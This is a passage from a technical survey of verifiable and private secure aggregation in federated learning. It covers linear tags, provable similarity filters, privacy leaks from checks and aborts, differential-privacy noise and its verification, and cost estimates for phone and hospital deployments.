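*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a simpler check that requires two servers. All clients share a secret key with one number for each entry of the update. Suppose the key is (3, 5), A's update is (4, 1) and B's is (7, 3). Each client multiplies each entry of its update by the matching number in the key and adds the results to get a tag, which is 17 for A and 36 for B. The servers add the updates and the tags without seeing any individual update or tag. The clients then compute the tag of the announced total, (11, 4), and get 53, which equals $17 + 36$. A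 false total of (12, 4) would give 56.

With 20,000 entries, a client needed 18 milliseconds for its computations and 9.5 for the check. But a server that knows the key can easily forge a total, such as (16, 1), which also gives 53. Since every client knows the key, one dishonest client could defeat the check by giving the server the key. Zhou excludes such collusion, which is a strong assumption for a large federation. Clients also generate the initial model from two random numbers, one from each server, so neither server can plant a backdoor in it.

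Simple checks can also be insecure. Zhou notes that researchers have broken VOSA, an earlier two-server scheme, and found problems in VerSA, another lightweight scheme.

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes a test that needs no tags or signatures. A client trains a harmless signal into its update, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor, and then looks for it in the combined model. If the signal is missing, the server may have left out the update, but a defence that suppresses backdoors might also have suppressed the signal. Finding the signal doesn't show that the server included everyone else's updates or added nothing of its own.

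### Why a filtered average is harder to prove

All these methods verify a plain sum, but a server that filters out suspicious updates also has to compare numbers and decide which updates to exclude. Participants can't check those decisions by multiplying commitments. If the server excludes C, the others could multiply only A's and B's commitments, but they would still need evidence that the rule required C's exclusion. They would also learn that C had failed.

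A proof that hides which clients were accepted has to treat accepted and rejected clients alike. It must also allow for the worst case, as a computation on hidden updates must, so rules based on sorting, such as the median, are especially demanding.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a filter that avoids sorting. It scales every update to length 1, adds up the scaled updates to get a reference, and rejects any update whose cosine similarity to the reference is below a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scaled updates add up to (1.4, 0.4).

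| Client | Update | Length | Scaled update | Product with the reference | Similarity | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.16 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.36 | 0.93 | Yes |
| C | (0, −10) | 10 | (0, −1) | −0.40 | −0.27 | No |

The average of the accepted updates is (3.5, 3.5). With C included, it would be about (2.3, −1). Scaling the updates first keeps C's greater length from pulling the reference towards C.

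Computing a similarity involves a square root and a division, both of which are difficult to prove. The server therefore proves an equivalent test. For a scaled update $u_i$, the reference $\bar u$ and the threshold $T$, it accepts the update if

$$\langle \bar u, u_i\rangle^2 \ge T^2\,\|\bar u\|_2^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar u, u_i\rangle \ge 0.$$

In the example, the right side of the first condition is $0.25 \times 2.12 = 0.53$. A passes with a square of 1.35, and C fails with 0.16. The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign, so an update that points directly away from the reference would otherwise pass.

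The complete protocol has four steps:

1. Each client posts signed commitments to its scaled entries and its length on a public board from which nobody can delete anything. It sends the server the actual numbers. The signature covers the round number, so the server can't reuse old commitments.
2. After a deadline, the server computes the reference and proves each client's product with it. Verifiers use all the valid commitments on the board, so the proof fails if the server leaves one out.
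3. The server commits to a 1 for each accepted client and a 0 for each rejected one, and proves that these bits agree with the test.
4. It multiplies each scaled update by the client's bit and original length, adds up the results, and proves that it divided the sum by the number of accepted clients.

Rejected updates thus enter the sum as zeros, and verifiers can't tell which updates the server rejected or how many. To show that it divided correctly, the server proves that the hidden sum $S$, the hidden number of accepted clients $m$ and the rounded average $z$ satisfy $2\,|mz - S| \le m$. With $S = 7$ and $m = 2$, a rounded average of 4 passes and 5 fails.

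In an optional version, the server multiplies each update by $1/(1 - \text{similarity})$, which gives more weight to updates close to the reference. The weights would be about 5 for A and 15 for B.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the filter also needs a norm bound. This would be easy to add, because each client already commits to the length of its update and would need only one short range proof.

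### Accuracy, proof times and scale

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter, without the optional weights, on handwriting, synthetic data and tweets. Between 10% and 40% of a few dozen clients were malicious and used one of six attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. On average, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The loss was 2.8 points with the median and 4.1 with Krum, though neither comes with a proof. An earlier filter by some of the same researchers, which is too complex to prove efficiently, lost 1.8 points, so making the filter provable lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points. The tests did not include backdoors.

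The researchers also estimated how long the proofs would take on a large cloud machine:

| Parameters | Clients | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

These times assume that the server doesn't conspire with clients to accept updates that aren't properly scaled. To rule this out, each client must provide another proof, which takes about 156 seconds for a million parameters. With 1,000 clients, verifying these proofs adds 1,682 seconds, bringing the total to about 42 minutes.

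Storage is a bigger obstacle for large federations. The board holds a commitment for every entry of every update. Each commitment is about 32 bytes, so a million parameters from 1,000 clients take 32 GB per round, compared with 160 MB for five hospitals.

### The server still sees the updates

The protocol's main limit is that the server receives every update in the clear, along with the random numbers used to make the commitments. The proofs hide the updates only from other clients and outside auditors. Masking the updates wouldn't help, because the server could no longer compute the similarities. The protocol therefore suits a group of hospitals that trust a coordinator with their updates but want evidence that it combined them correctly.

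*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this limit by using two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. The servers create a random number that none of them knows and publish it encrypted under a joint key, so decryption requires every server. Each client multiplies its update by this encrypted number, which disguises and encrypts the update in one step. To run Krum, for example, the servers compute the distances between the encrypted, disguised updates and decrypt only those distances. They can then compare the distances directly, because multiplying all updates by the same number doesn't change which distances are larger. Each server checks the others' results against the clients' commitments, and an honest server refuses to help with the decryption if a check fails. The design also works with the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and Kasyap and colleagues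 report that it runs up to ten times faster than ELSA.

However, the commitments appear to undermine the privacy the encryption provides. A client publishes $g^u$ for each entry $u$, with no random number to hide it, and everyone knows $g$. If the entries have 16 bits, anyone can compute $g^u$ for all 65,536 possible values and see which one matches. Pedersen commitments would prevent this by including a random number in each commitment, but the servers' checks would then have to account for those numbers.

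## What the checks cost in privacy

PRoVeFL's guessable commitments are a design flaw that can be fixed, but other leaks remain even when every commitment and proof works as intended. The outcome of a check depends on the hidden data, so anyone who learns the outcome learns something about the data.

### What a rejection reveals

A server that tests whether a hidden update is longer than 5 gets one yes-or-no answer. If it can repeat the test with other bounds, it can halve the remaining range each time, and eight answers narrow a length between 0 and 16 down to an interval of about 0.06. The server can learn little about any single entry from an update's length, but it may be able to tell that a client's data have changed. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, clients that switched from handwriting to house numbers sent much longer updates. A hospital that began to admit a new kind of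 patient might stand out in the same way.

A bound based on the median update length creates this leak if clients report their lengths openly. AlphaFL avoids the leak by computing the bound from the hidden updates, which requires extra work from two servers.

A rejection under a norm bound reveals nothing about honest clients, because they scale down their updates to fit and always pass. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) relies on this, and its two servers learn only whether each update is within the bound. Honest clients can, however, fail rules that test direction or accuracy. If a similarity filter rejects one hospital in every round, everyone who sees the decisions can infer that its patients are unusual. AlphaFL prevents this by hiding the decisions, but that also hides repeat offenders.

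### Sums that differ by one client

Suppose four hospitals' values add up to 57. If the server then removes one hospital and gets 45 for the other three, the removed hospital's value must be 12. This is a particular risk for protocols that remove cheaters, because each removal changes the group being summed.

This is another reason the decryptors in *Armadillo* agree on a single final group of clients before they reveal any totals. A decryptor also stops if too few clients sent messages. With 1,000 clients and limits of 5% for dropouts and 5% for corrupt clients, the minimum is 900. Because of these checks, the server has to wait for all complaints before it learns anything, and a round with too many missing clients produces no result.

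Protocols that abort and retry can have the same problem. In RoFL, a client working with the server could spoil the masks by an amount they both know. The server could then correct the abandoned round's total and compare it with the next attempt's total. If one honest client is missing from the next attempt and the others send the same updates again, the difference reveals the missing client's update.

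Sums from different rounds can also be combined. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that secure aggregation protects each round separately, while updates may hardly change from one round to the next, for instance when training has nearly converged. Suppose A and B add up to 32, B and C to 45, and A and C to 37. No two of these groups differ by just one client, but the server can still work out that A's value is

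$$\frac{32 + 37 - 45}{2} = 12.$$

Clients can prevent this by always taking part in the same groups. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (2019) describes an early version of this approach for systems in which each client trains only some parts of a model and the choice of parts is private. If a client always joins with the same 49 others, the server learns only which parts the 50 clients use as a group, however many rounds they complete.

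Fixed groups are hard to maintain with unreliable phones. If each phone is available 95% of the time, all 50 members of a group are available in only 8% of rounds. With groups of five, this rises to 77%, but each sum then hides a client among only four others. Five hospitals can easily form a fixed group, but if one drops out and the server rejects another, two of the remaining three can collude to expose the third.

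Even well-chosen groups may not be enough to protect privacy. In *SRATTA*, Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) recovered training examples from aggregated models alone and worked out which examples came from the same client. Their attack applies to models whose first layer connects every input to every unit. They argue that clients should actively protect their own privacy instead of leaving it to the aggregation protocol.

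### Aborts that depend on hidden data

Stopping a run when someone cheats is safe only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on honest parties' data. In the earlier multiplication of hidden $x$ and $y$, a server that announced a share 1 too high changed the product by $y$. Suppose $y$ is a diagnosis, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, and the servers check only the finished product. The product is still correct if the patient is healthy, but the check fails if the patient is ill, so the cheating server learns the diagnosis from whether the run stops.

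The remedy is to check the announced value itself. SPDZ does this with authentication codes, so a failed check stops the run regardless of the diagnosis. This requires a code for every hidden value.

The random projections that ACORN-detect and *Armadillo* use to rule out wraparound can leak in a similar way. The client adds a random mask to each projection before revealing it. If the projection is 5 and the mask lies between −100 and 100, a masked value of 103 would show that the projection is at least 3. To prevent this, the client starts again with a new mask whenever the masked value is outside −90 to 90. For any projection between −10 and 10, every permitted value is then equally likely, and the chance of a restart is the same.

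A projection of 30 would still cause more restarts than a projection of 5. *Armadillo* therefore sets the limits so high that an honest client's projections exceed them with a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. These high limits make the test so imprecise. A client also needs about 2.7 attempts on average.

*Armadillo*'s protection against copied key shares depends on the round number, so every attempt to run the protocol needs a new number, including attempts after a crash. If a server restarted a failed round under the same number and assigned a client's place to someone else, the newcomer's copies of the earlier client's shares would be valid.

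### Joint proofs from false inputs

Sometimes several parties need to prove something about their combined data. For example, two banks might want to show an auditor that a payment recorded by one matches a receipt recorded by the other, without revealing either amount. They can use MPC to produce a single zero-knowledge proof. But an ordinary zero-knowledge proof protects a prover who knows that the statement is true, and neither bank can tell from its own records whether the amounts match.

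*Malicious Security in Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that a joint proof computed from invalid inputs can reveal honest parties' data. As a simplified example, suppose the proof includes the difference between the two banks' hidden amounts. If the amounts match, the difference is 0 and reveals nothing. If a dishonest bank enters 0, the difference reveals the other bank's amount, even though the proof fails.

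To prevent this, *Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Goel, 2025) recommends that the parties check their combined inputs inside MPC before they compute the proof. The check takes extra computation and still reveals whether the inputs were valid. A bank that enters 100 can therefore find out whether the other bank's amount is also 100, but if it isn't, the first bank doesn't learn the amount.

Garg, Goel and colleagues also found that the usual methods for securing MPC against malicious parties are not safe in general if applied unchanged to such proofs. However, when most parties are honest, several widely used proof systems don't need these methods to compute the proof. Anyone can check the finished proof, so the parties don't have to verify every step that produced it. This removes much of the overhead, but the inputs still need checking first. Whether this shortcut can work without an honest majority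 is an open question.

### The gap in the privacy proofs for RoFL and ACORN-detect

The dispute over RoFL and ACORN-detect concerns a standard method for proving privacy. The proof describes a simulator, a hypothetical program that is given only the sum of the updates and generates fake versions of all the clients' messages. If the server can't distinguish the fake messages from real ones, the real messages reveal nothing beyond the sum.

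A malicious server makes this harder because it can receive the masked updates first and then choose which clients to declare missing. Suppose the simulator has sent 899, 331 and 783 for clients A, B and C, and the server then declares C missing. The simulator now receives the sum of A's and B's true values, which is 11. A's and B's messages add up to 230 modulo 1000, so their masks must add up to 219.

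Without input checks, the simulator can still choose such masks, because clients derive their masks from a hash function, which the proof treats as a table of random numbers that the simulator fills in when needed. In RoFL and ACORN-detect, the clients' commitments to their masks prevent this.

A simulator could get around this if it knew a secret relation between the commitment scheme's public constants. In the toy group modulo 23, 3 equals $2^8$. Someone who knows this can open the commitment 9 as a 6 with the random number 4, or as a 4 with the random number 7. *Armadillo* acknowledges that such a route may exist and that its argument doesn't rule out protocols secure against malicious servers. It mentions secret-sharing the entire update as a way to avoid the problem, though this increases traffic. Until someone closes the gap, a defender should rely on these two protocols only against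 a semi-honest server.

### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result, including from several results combined. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person or one client, and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

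With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a tiny $\delta$, one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Each further release from the same data weakens the guarantee. The protected unit is usually a single patient's record for hospitals and everything one client contributes for phones.

The standard method clips each contribution to a maximum length $B$ and adds random noise to the sum. If each sum in the hospital example has noise with a standard deviation of 20, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of about 28, so the removed hospital's 12 is no longer recognisable.

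Clipping serves both privacy and robustness. An honest client can do the clipping that its own privacy depends on, but robustness requires malicious clients to clip as well, so the server still needs the norm proofs.

The noise can be large compared with the update. For a single release with $\varepsilon < 1$, Gu and colleagues give the condition

$$\delta \;\ge\; \tfrac{4}{5}\,e^{-(\sigma\varepsilon)^2/2},$$

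where the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of $\sigma B$. With $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ has to be about 4.8. If $B = 5$ and 1,000 clients take part, the noise in each entry of the average is 0.024. Over 262,144 entries, this adds up to a noise vector of length 12, more than twice the maximum length of the average update. With five clients, its length would be about 2,460. Hiding a whole client therefore requires a large federation, while hiding one patient's record in a hospital can take much less noise.

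*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested federated training of large language models with $B = 5$ and found that the largest $\sigma$ that kept training stable was 0.0001, about 48,000 times smaller than the value in the example above. The paper doesn't count a $\sigma$ this small as a practical privacy defence.

### Who adds the noise

The total noise depends on whom the clients trust. The next table applies formulas from Gu and colleagues to 100 clients, with the same privacy guarantee in every row.

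| Who adds the noise | Required trust | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One server | The server, which sees every update | $\sigma$ |
| Each client, in full | None in the server or other clients | $10\sigma$ |
| Each client, a small part | At least 50 clients that don't collude | $1.4\sigma$ |
| Two servers (PRECAD) | Both follow the protocol and don't collude | $\sigma$ to $1.4\sigma$ |

PRECAD needs the larger amount of noise if one server may share its information with an attacker. That server could subtract the noise it added, so the other server's noise must be enough to protect privacy by itself.

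The noise that the servers add also limits poisoning. Suppose the whole training run has $\varepsilon = 1$ for each client, and a certain backdoor would appear by chance in 1% of runs. Ignoring $\delta$, one malicious client can raise this to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five, the guarantee no longer gives a useful limit.

Noise added by clients has the opposite effect because, as Gu and colleagues explain, malicious clients can leave it out, so honest updates become less precise while harmful ones keep their full effect. Noise also makes small attacks harder to detect. If honest clients add noise of 0.05 to each of 262,144 entries, the noise alone has a length of about 26. A server that checks the noisy updates must raise its limit on length from 5 to more than 26, and an attacker can use all of that length for a backdoor. The attacker can also claim that the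 harmful vector is its noise, since any vector could in principle come from a random draw.

More noise doesn't always weaken a particular attack on privacy, either. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studied a client that sends malicious updates to reconstruct other clients' data. In the first 20 rounds, stronger noise sometimes made the reconstructions more accurate, although it reduced leakage later. This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which limits what the best possible attack can achieve but doesn't guarantee that every weaker attack gets steadily worse as noise increases.

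*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that some conflict between privacy and robustness is unavoidable. Any training method that is both differentially private and robust to a given number of malicious clients has a minimum error, which better filters may approach but can't go below. Part of the argument is that the server can't tell which of several possible groups of clients is the honest one, so its model has to work acceptably for all of them. The noise added for privacy makes the groups even harder to tell apart.

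### Proving that the noise is random

A dishonest server can weaken privacy by adding too little noise, and an odd result doesn't prove cheating because noise is supposed to vary. Two servers can also collude. If one draws the noise $r$ and the other uses $-r$, each value looks perfectly random, but the two cancel. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) describes these problems and a way to prove that noise is genuine. It also reports that a backdoor hidden in a differential-privacy library could greatly weaken the library's protection without outsiders being able to detect it.

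In their protocol, neither the server nor the verifier can choose the noise alone:

1. The server commits to a secret number, say 40.
2. The verifier then announces a random number, say 75.
3. The server adds them to get the seed, which is 14 modulo 101, and generates the noise from it.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it used this seed and added the resulting noise.

The verifier doesn't know the 40, so it can't calculate the noise and subtract it. With several servers, the verifier gives each one a separate random number, which prevents them from coordinating their noise.

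The noise follows a discrete Laplace distribution, in which larger values become steadily less likely. The server builds it from two random binary numbers and subtracts one from the other. If $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the result, digit $i$ of each number is 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{2^i \varepsilon/\Delta}}.$$

With $\varepsilon/\Delta = 0.5$, the first three digits are 1 with probabilities of about 38%, 27% and 12%. To draw the second digit, the server can combine eight fair coin flips into a number from 0 to 255 and set the digit to 1 if the number is below 69. The steps are relatively easy to prove because there are always the same number of them.

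An earlier method, which adds up many coin flips, needs over 30 minutes for a single number at a very strict privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 0.001$). Sun and He report that their method generates proofs 50 to 4,000,000 times faster, with the largest gains at the strictest settings, but they estimated the older method's longest times instead of measuring them.

The same idea could prevent a client from passing off a backdoor as noise, but the client would have to prove a separate noise draw for every entry of its update. Laplace noise also works poorly for long updates because its scale depends on the sum of the entries' absolute values, which for 262,144 entries can be 512 times the L2 norm. At $\varepsilon$ near 1, each entry would need roughly 150 times as much noise as with the normal distribution.

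It is harder to prove that normally distributed noise was generated correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that common differential-privacy methods don't translate easily into the equations that zero-knowledge proofs require. Existing proofs for normal noise use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can leak information. The usual method for generating a whole-number version of this noise draws candidates and discards some, so the number of steps varies. Sun and He explain that revealing which candidates the server kept would simplify the proof but add work for the verifier and make the remaining privacy harder to calculate.

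## Adding up the cost for two example deployments

The cost of a defence depends mostly on the number of participants, the length of their updates and who supplies the computing. Two budgets illustrate this, one for 1,000 phones and one for five hospitals. Both combine published measurements with 2026 prices, and an asterisk marks every figure scaled up or down from a measurement.

### A thousand phones

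Suppose 1,000 phones train an image classifier with 262,000 parameters. If each phone proves with RoFL that every entry of its update is in range, one round requires

$$1{,}000 \times 51\text{ MB} = 51\text{ GB}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 20\text{ s} = 20{,}000\text{ s} \approx 5.6\text{ hours}$$

of uploads and server time. Lycklama and colleagues measured the 20 seconds on a rented machine with 16 virtual processors, which cost $0.768 an hour in January 2026 according to Holori's *c5d.4xlarge*. The server's work for one round therefore costs about $4.27. If the server checks only a random sample of entries, it needs 3 seconds per phone, or 50 minutes and $0.64 in total.

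Bell and colleagues give ACORN-detect's traffic as 1.03 MB per client for a group of this size, or about 1 GB for all phones. Their server needed 143 seconds for 500 clients, so 1,000 should take at most about 290 seconds.

| One round with 1,000 phones | RoFL, every entry | RoFL, random sample | ACORN-detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload per phone | 51 MB | 51 MB | 1.03 MB |
| Upload time at 14.78 Mbps | 28 s | 28 s | 0.6 s |
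| Client's computing time | 477 s | 28 s* | 229 s* |
| Message rounds | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Waiting for messages | 72–135 s* | 72–135 s* | 84–158 s* |
| Server time | 5.3–5.6 h | 50 min | 4.8 min* |
| Price of server time | $4.05–4.27 | $0.64 | $0.06* |

The client times for RoFL assume that a phone is about as fast as a cloud machine with two virtual processors. Sampling made the computation 17 times faster on a stronger machine, and the table assumes the same gain here. The client time for ACORN-detect is triple the laptop's 76 seconds, because the phone that Bell and colleagues tested was about three times slower. The waiting times are based on the simulation in *Armadillo*, where the server waited 12 seconds per message round in a three-round protocol and 22.5 seconds in a nine-round one. Its messages were under 1 MB, so a RoFL server, which receives larger messages, would have to wait longer.

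The upload speed is the worldwide mobile average for December 2025, from TechAfrica News' *UAE Tops Global Mobile Internet Speeds, Libya Lags Behind* (2026). Other figures are similar. SpeedOf.Me gives 22 Mbps for mobile devices in the first half of 2026, and Telecompetitor reports a median of 13.94 Mbps for the fastest US carrier. At these speeds, RoFL's 51 MB takes 19 to 29 seconds. But a phone with a 2 Mbps connection would need over three minutes, and the server would have to wait for it or drop it. Faster networks may not shorten uploads much soon. Ookla's *Beyond Download Speed* (2026) found that the typical operator gives uploads only about 10% of its throughput, and that this share had fallen or stayed flat in 12 of 22 markets since 2023.

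The operator doesn't pay for most of this. According to CloudZero, Amazon's cloud charges nothing for incoming data and at most $0.09 per GB for outgoing data, so sending the model to 1,000 phones adds no more than about 9 cents. Users supply the upload and the battery power. The phones together compute for about 132 hours per round under RoFL with full checks, compared with about 64 hours* under ACORN-detect. Lycklama and colleagues consider 51 MB acceptable because it equals a few minutes of compressed HD video. That is reasonable for a phone that takes part once on Wi-Fi, but less so for one that takes part every night on a small data allowance.

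These figures multiply over a whole training run, and Lycklama and colleagues trained a classifier of about this size for 160 rounds. With 1,000 phones per round, that many rounds would cost roughly $680* for full checks, $100* for sampling and $10* for ACORN-detect. Full checks would also keep one server busy for over five weeks*. Ten servers could finish in under four days for the same price, since cloud providers charge by machine-hour. An operator is therefore more likely to reject a protocol because of the burden on users than because of the server bill.

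Failed rounds change the comparison. If 0.1% of clients use masks that don't cancel, the server needs 2.7 attempts on average, and each failed attempt wastes the phones' proofs. On a laptop, 1,000 ACORN-detect clients need about 21 hours of computing per attempt, or 57 hours* per successful round. *Armadillo* needs only one attempt, at about 67 hours*, though on a faster processor. The two are roughly level at this rate of sabotage. If 0.2% of clients sabotage rounds, ACORN-detect needs 7.4 attempts on average and *Armadillo* is clearly better, even though its uploads are larger, at about 8.5 MB* per phone.

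### From a million parameters to a billion

The client's work grows in proportion to the number of parameters $\ell$. For RoFL with full checks on the stronger machine, this gives

$$T(\ell) \approx 154\text{ s} \times \frac{\ell}{262{,}000},$$

which is 588 seconds, or about 10 minutes, for one million parameters. For one billion, it is 588,000 seconds, or 163 hours.

| Length of the update | RoFL, client time | RoFL, upload | ACORN-detect, client time | ACORN-detect, upload |
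|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | 154 s | 51 MB | 76 s | 0.84 MB |
| 1 million | 10 min* | 195 MB* | 5 min | 3.4 MB |
| 4.2 million | 41 min* | 816 MB* | 20 min* | 14 MB* |
| 1 billion | 163 h* | 195 GB* | 79 h* | 3.2 GB* |

A phone would need about three times as long, so a billion-parameter proof under RoFL would take it roughly three weeks. Sampling would reduce the stronger machine's 163 hours to at most about 10, but the client would still have to upload 195 GB, which takes 29 hours at the average mobile speed. The server's bill would no longer be small either, because full checks on 1,000 such updates would take about 21,000 machine-hours and cost around $16,000* per round.

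These are linear extrapolations over a factor of nearly 4,000, and memory would probably run out first. ACORN-detect's server ran out of memory at half a million parameters on a laptop with 16 GB. Using two servers would reduce traffic, but PINE, whose check adds almost nothing to a long update, would still need about 8 GB* per client, or 72 minutes of uploading, which is far too much for a phone to send every round.

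*Armadillo* puts large language models out of scope because training them in federated learning is "generally impractical". This is true of full updates, but a client can also train only a small adapter with LoRA, the method described earlier that uses two thin matrices. For a matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ has

$$r\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

trainable numbers. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 1, this is 8,192. One such adapter in each of 32 layers adds up to 262,144 numbers, almost exactly the length in the phone budget. Rank 8 with two adapted matrices per layer gives 4.2 million, the third row of the table. A hospital's server could produce such a proof in well under an hour, while a phone would need about an hour with ACORN-detect and two with RoFL.

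Adapters shorten the proof, but the client still has to run the whole model to train them. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, too much for most phones. A one-billion-parameter model takes up 2 GB, and sending it to 1,000 new phones would cost up to $180. That is far more than it costs to check their adapters, although each phone needs the model only once.

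A norm bound also has a different effect on adapters than on a full update. The model changes by the product of the adapter's two thin matrices, which can be larger than either matrix. If each matrix were a single number, 3 and 4 would have a combined norm of 5 but a product of 12. Averaging causes a related problem. If one client sends the pair (1, 3) and another sends (3, 1), each pair has a product of 3, but the averaged pair is (2, 2), which has a product of 4. Clients can avoid both problems by keeping one matrix fixed and training only the other, which also halves the number of values in the update. A defender would still have to set a new bound, because Lycklama and colleagues tested their bounds on full updates to small image classifiers.

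### Five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals secret-share their records among three servers, which train a network wholly on hidden data. As a baseline, take the digit classifier with 431,000 parameters from the tests of Arc, the auditing system. One pass through the training data took 123 minutes with semi-honest servers. If the servers cost as much as the machine in the phone budget, ten passes come to

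$$10 \times 2.05\text{ h} \times 3 \times \$0.768 \approx \$47.$$

The hospitals can then pay for security with abort, for tests of the inputs and for records that allow later audits.

| | Time for ten passes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest training | 20.5 h* | $47* |
| Training with abort, 1.6 times slower | 33 h* | $76* |
| Training with abort, 49 times slower | 42 days* | $2,300* |
| Added by tests of the inputs | 2 min* | $0.12* |
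| Added by commitments for later audits | At most 13 min* | $0.50* |

The two ratios for training with abort are the extremes reported earlier, from Falcon's neural network training and from the gene statistics. The lower ratio is probably more accurate, but it isn't a firm guide. The difference between $76 and $2,300 hardly matters to a hospital, but a six-week wait might, so hospitals should time a single pass under both kinds of security before committing to one.

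Traffic can cost more than computing. By the figures reported earlier, Falcon's CIFAR-10 network needs 53 hours of computing and 842 GB of traffic with semi-honest servers, and 86 hours and 4,630 GB with protection against a malicious one. If the servers are with different cloud providers that charge $0.09 per GB, the semi-honest version costs about $76 for traffic and $122 for computing, while the protected version costs about $417 for traffic and $198 for computing. The hospitals could avoid much of the traffic cost by placing the servers in one data centre, but whoever runs it might then be able to reach all the shares.

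The estimate for input tests starts from the 29 seconds that HOLMES took for two parties with about 41,000 records each. With five parties, each has to convince four others instead of one, so the estimate is four times as long. Arc's commitments added 1.3 minutes to one pass, and the table is based on the assumption that they add the same time to every pass. The audit takes longer: if the servers briefly retrain the model once for each hospital, and each retraining takes a tenth of the original training time, one audit takes half as long as the training did.

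Input tests and commitments add so little overhead here that the hospitals have little reason to skip them. It is harder to agree on tests that all five hospitals would pass if they were honest. Whether security with abort is worth the extra computing depends more on who runs the servers. It is worth it if three of the hospitals run them, because each has both a stake in the model and the means to alter it. It makes less difference if independent operators run the servers under contracts that all five hospitals can enforce.

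Trusted hardware would cost less than any form of MPC. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists a 10% surcharge for SEV-SNP, a mode in which certain AMD processors protect a virtual machine's memory and can attest what it is running. This surcharge and the overhead of up to 12% reported for ExclaveFL would together make attested training cost about 23%* more than ordinary training.

### What a penalty can replace

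A contract deters a rational cheat only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If cheating brings a gain of $G$ and the others detect and prove it with probability $p$, the penalty $F$ must satisfy

$$F > \frac{G}{p}.$$

If a participant could gain $1 million by cheating, a penalty of just over $1 million is enough to deter them when detection is certain. With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, which many hospitals could not pay.

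Penalties therefore work best against cheating that leaves evidence. A hospital that refuses to help decrypt the finished model, or to re-enter its data for an audit, identifies itself. The damage is also easy to calculate, since repeating the training in the example above costs $76 and takes a day and a half. Hospitals in this situation can reasonably settle for security with abort and use contract penalties to deal with repeated sabotage, instead of paying for a protocol that always finishes.

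But to charge only the cheater under the contract, the hospitals need a protocol that can prove who cheated. In the earlier example with three servers, Server 1 received 34 from one server and 39 from the other for the same piece. Signed messages would show who sent each number, but not which number was right. The hospitals could divide the loss between the two suspects, but then an honest server would always pay a share.

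Hospitals can also use a contract instead of proofs of training if they audit a sample of the work. Free-riding saves a hospital little, so even a modest penalty outweighs the gain. Inspecting the original patient records could also deter hospitals from inventing data, which no proof about a committed dataset can rule out.

Penalties are a poor substitute for protecting the data. Two servers that pool their shares leave no trace in the protocol, so $p$ is close to zero, and a payment afterwards doesn't make the patients' records private again. A penalty also doesn't deter an intruder who works through a hospital's network, though it gives the hospital a reason to secure that network. The contract does little against poisoned data unless hospitals commit to their datasets before training, because an accused hospital could otherwise present a clean one.

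### Choosing a set of checks

The size limits in the next table are judgement calls. For phones with a single server, the limit is one million parameters, a size at which an ACORN-detect proof already takes about 15 minutes*. In every row, the finished model should also be tested before release, since none of these checks rules out a backdoor.

| Participants | Trust in the servers | Size | Reasonable checks |
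|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of phones | One server that follows the protocol | Updates of up to 1 million parameters | Checks against fake accounts, and norm proofs with ACORN-detect, or *Armadillo* if clients keep spoiling rounds |
| Thousands of phones | Two servers that don't collude | Updates of up to 10 million parameters | Checks against fake accounts and PINE, or AlphaFL if one server might falsify the total |
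| Thousands of phones | Either of the above | Language model small enough to run on a phone | The same checks, applied to an adapter with one matrix fixed |
| Five hospitals | A coordinator that may see every update but might combine them wrongly | Updates of up to 1 million parameters | The provable filter of Lesaignoux and colleagues with a norm bound, and signed records |
| Five hospitals | Three servers, at most one of them malicious | Models of up to a few million parameters | MPC with abort, signed records, mild input tests, and commitments for later audits |
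| Five hospitals | No server may see an update, but the hospitals trust a processor manufacturer | Large language model | Adapters with norm proofs, attested training, and penalties backed by sample audits |
| A few competing companies | Each trusts only itself | Linear model | Helen, with penalties for blocking the result |
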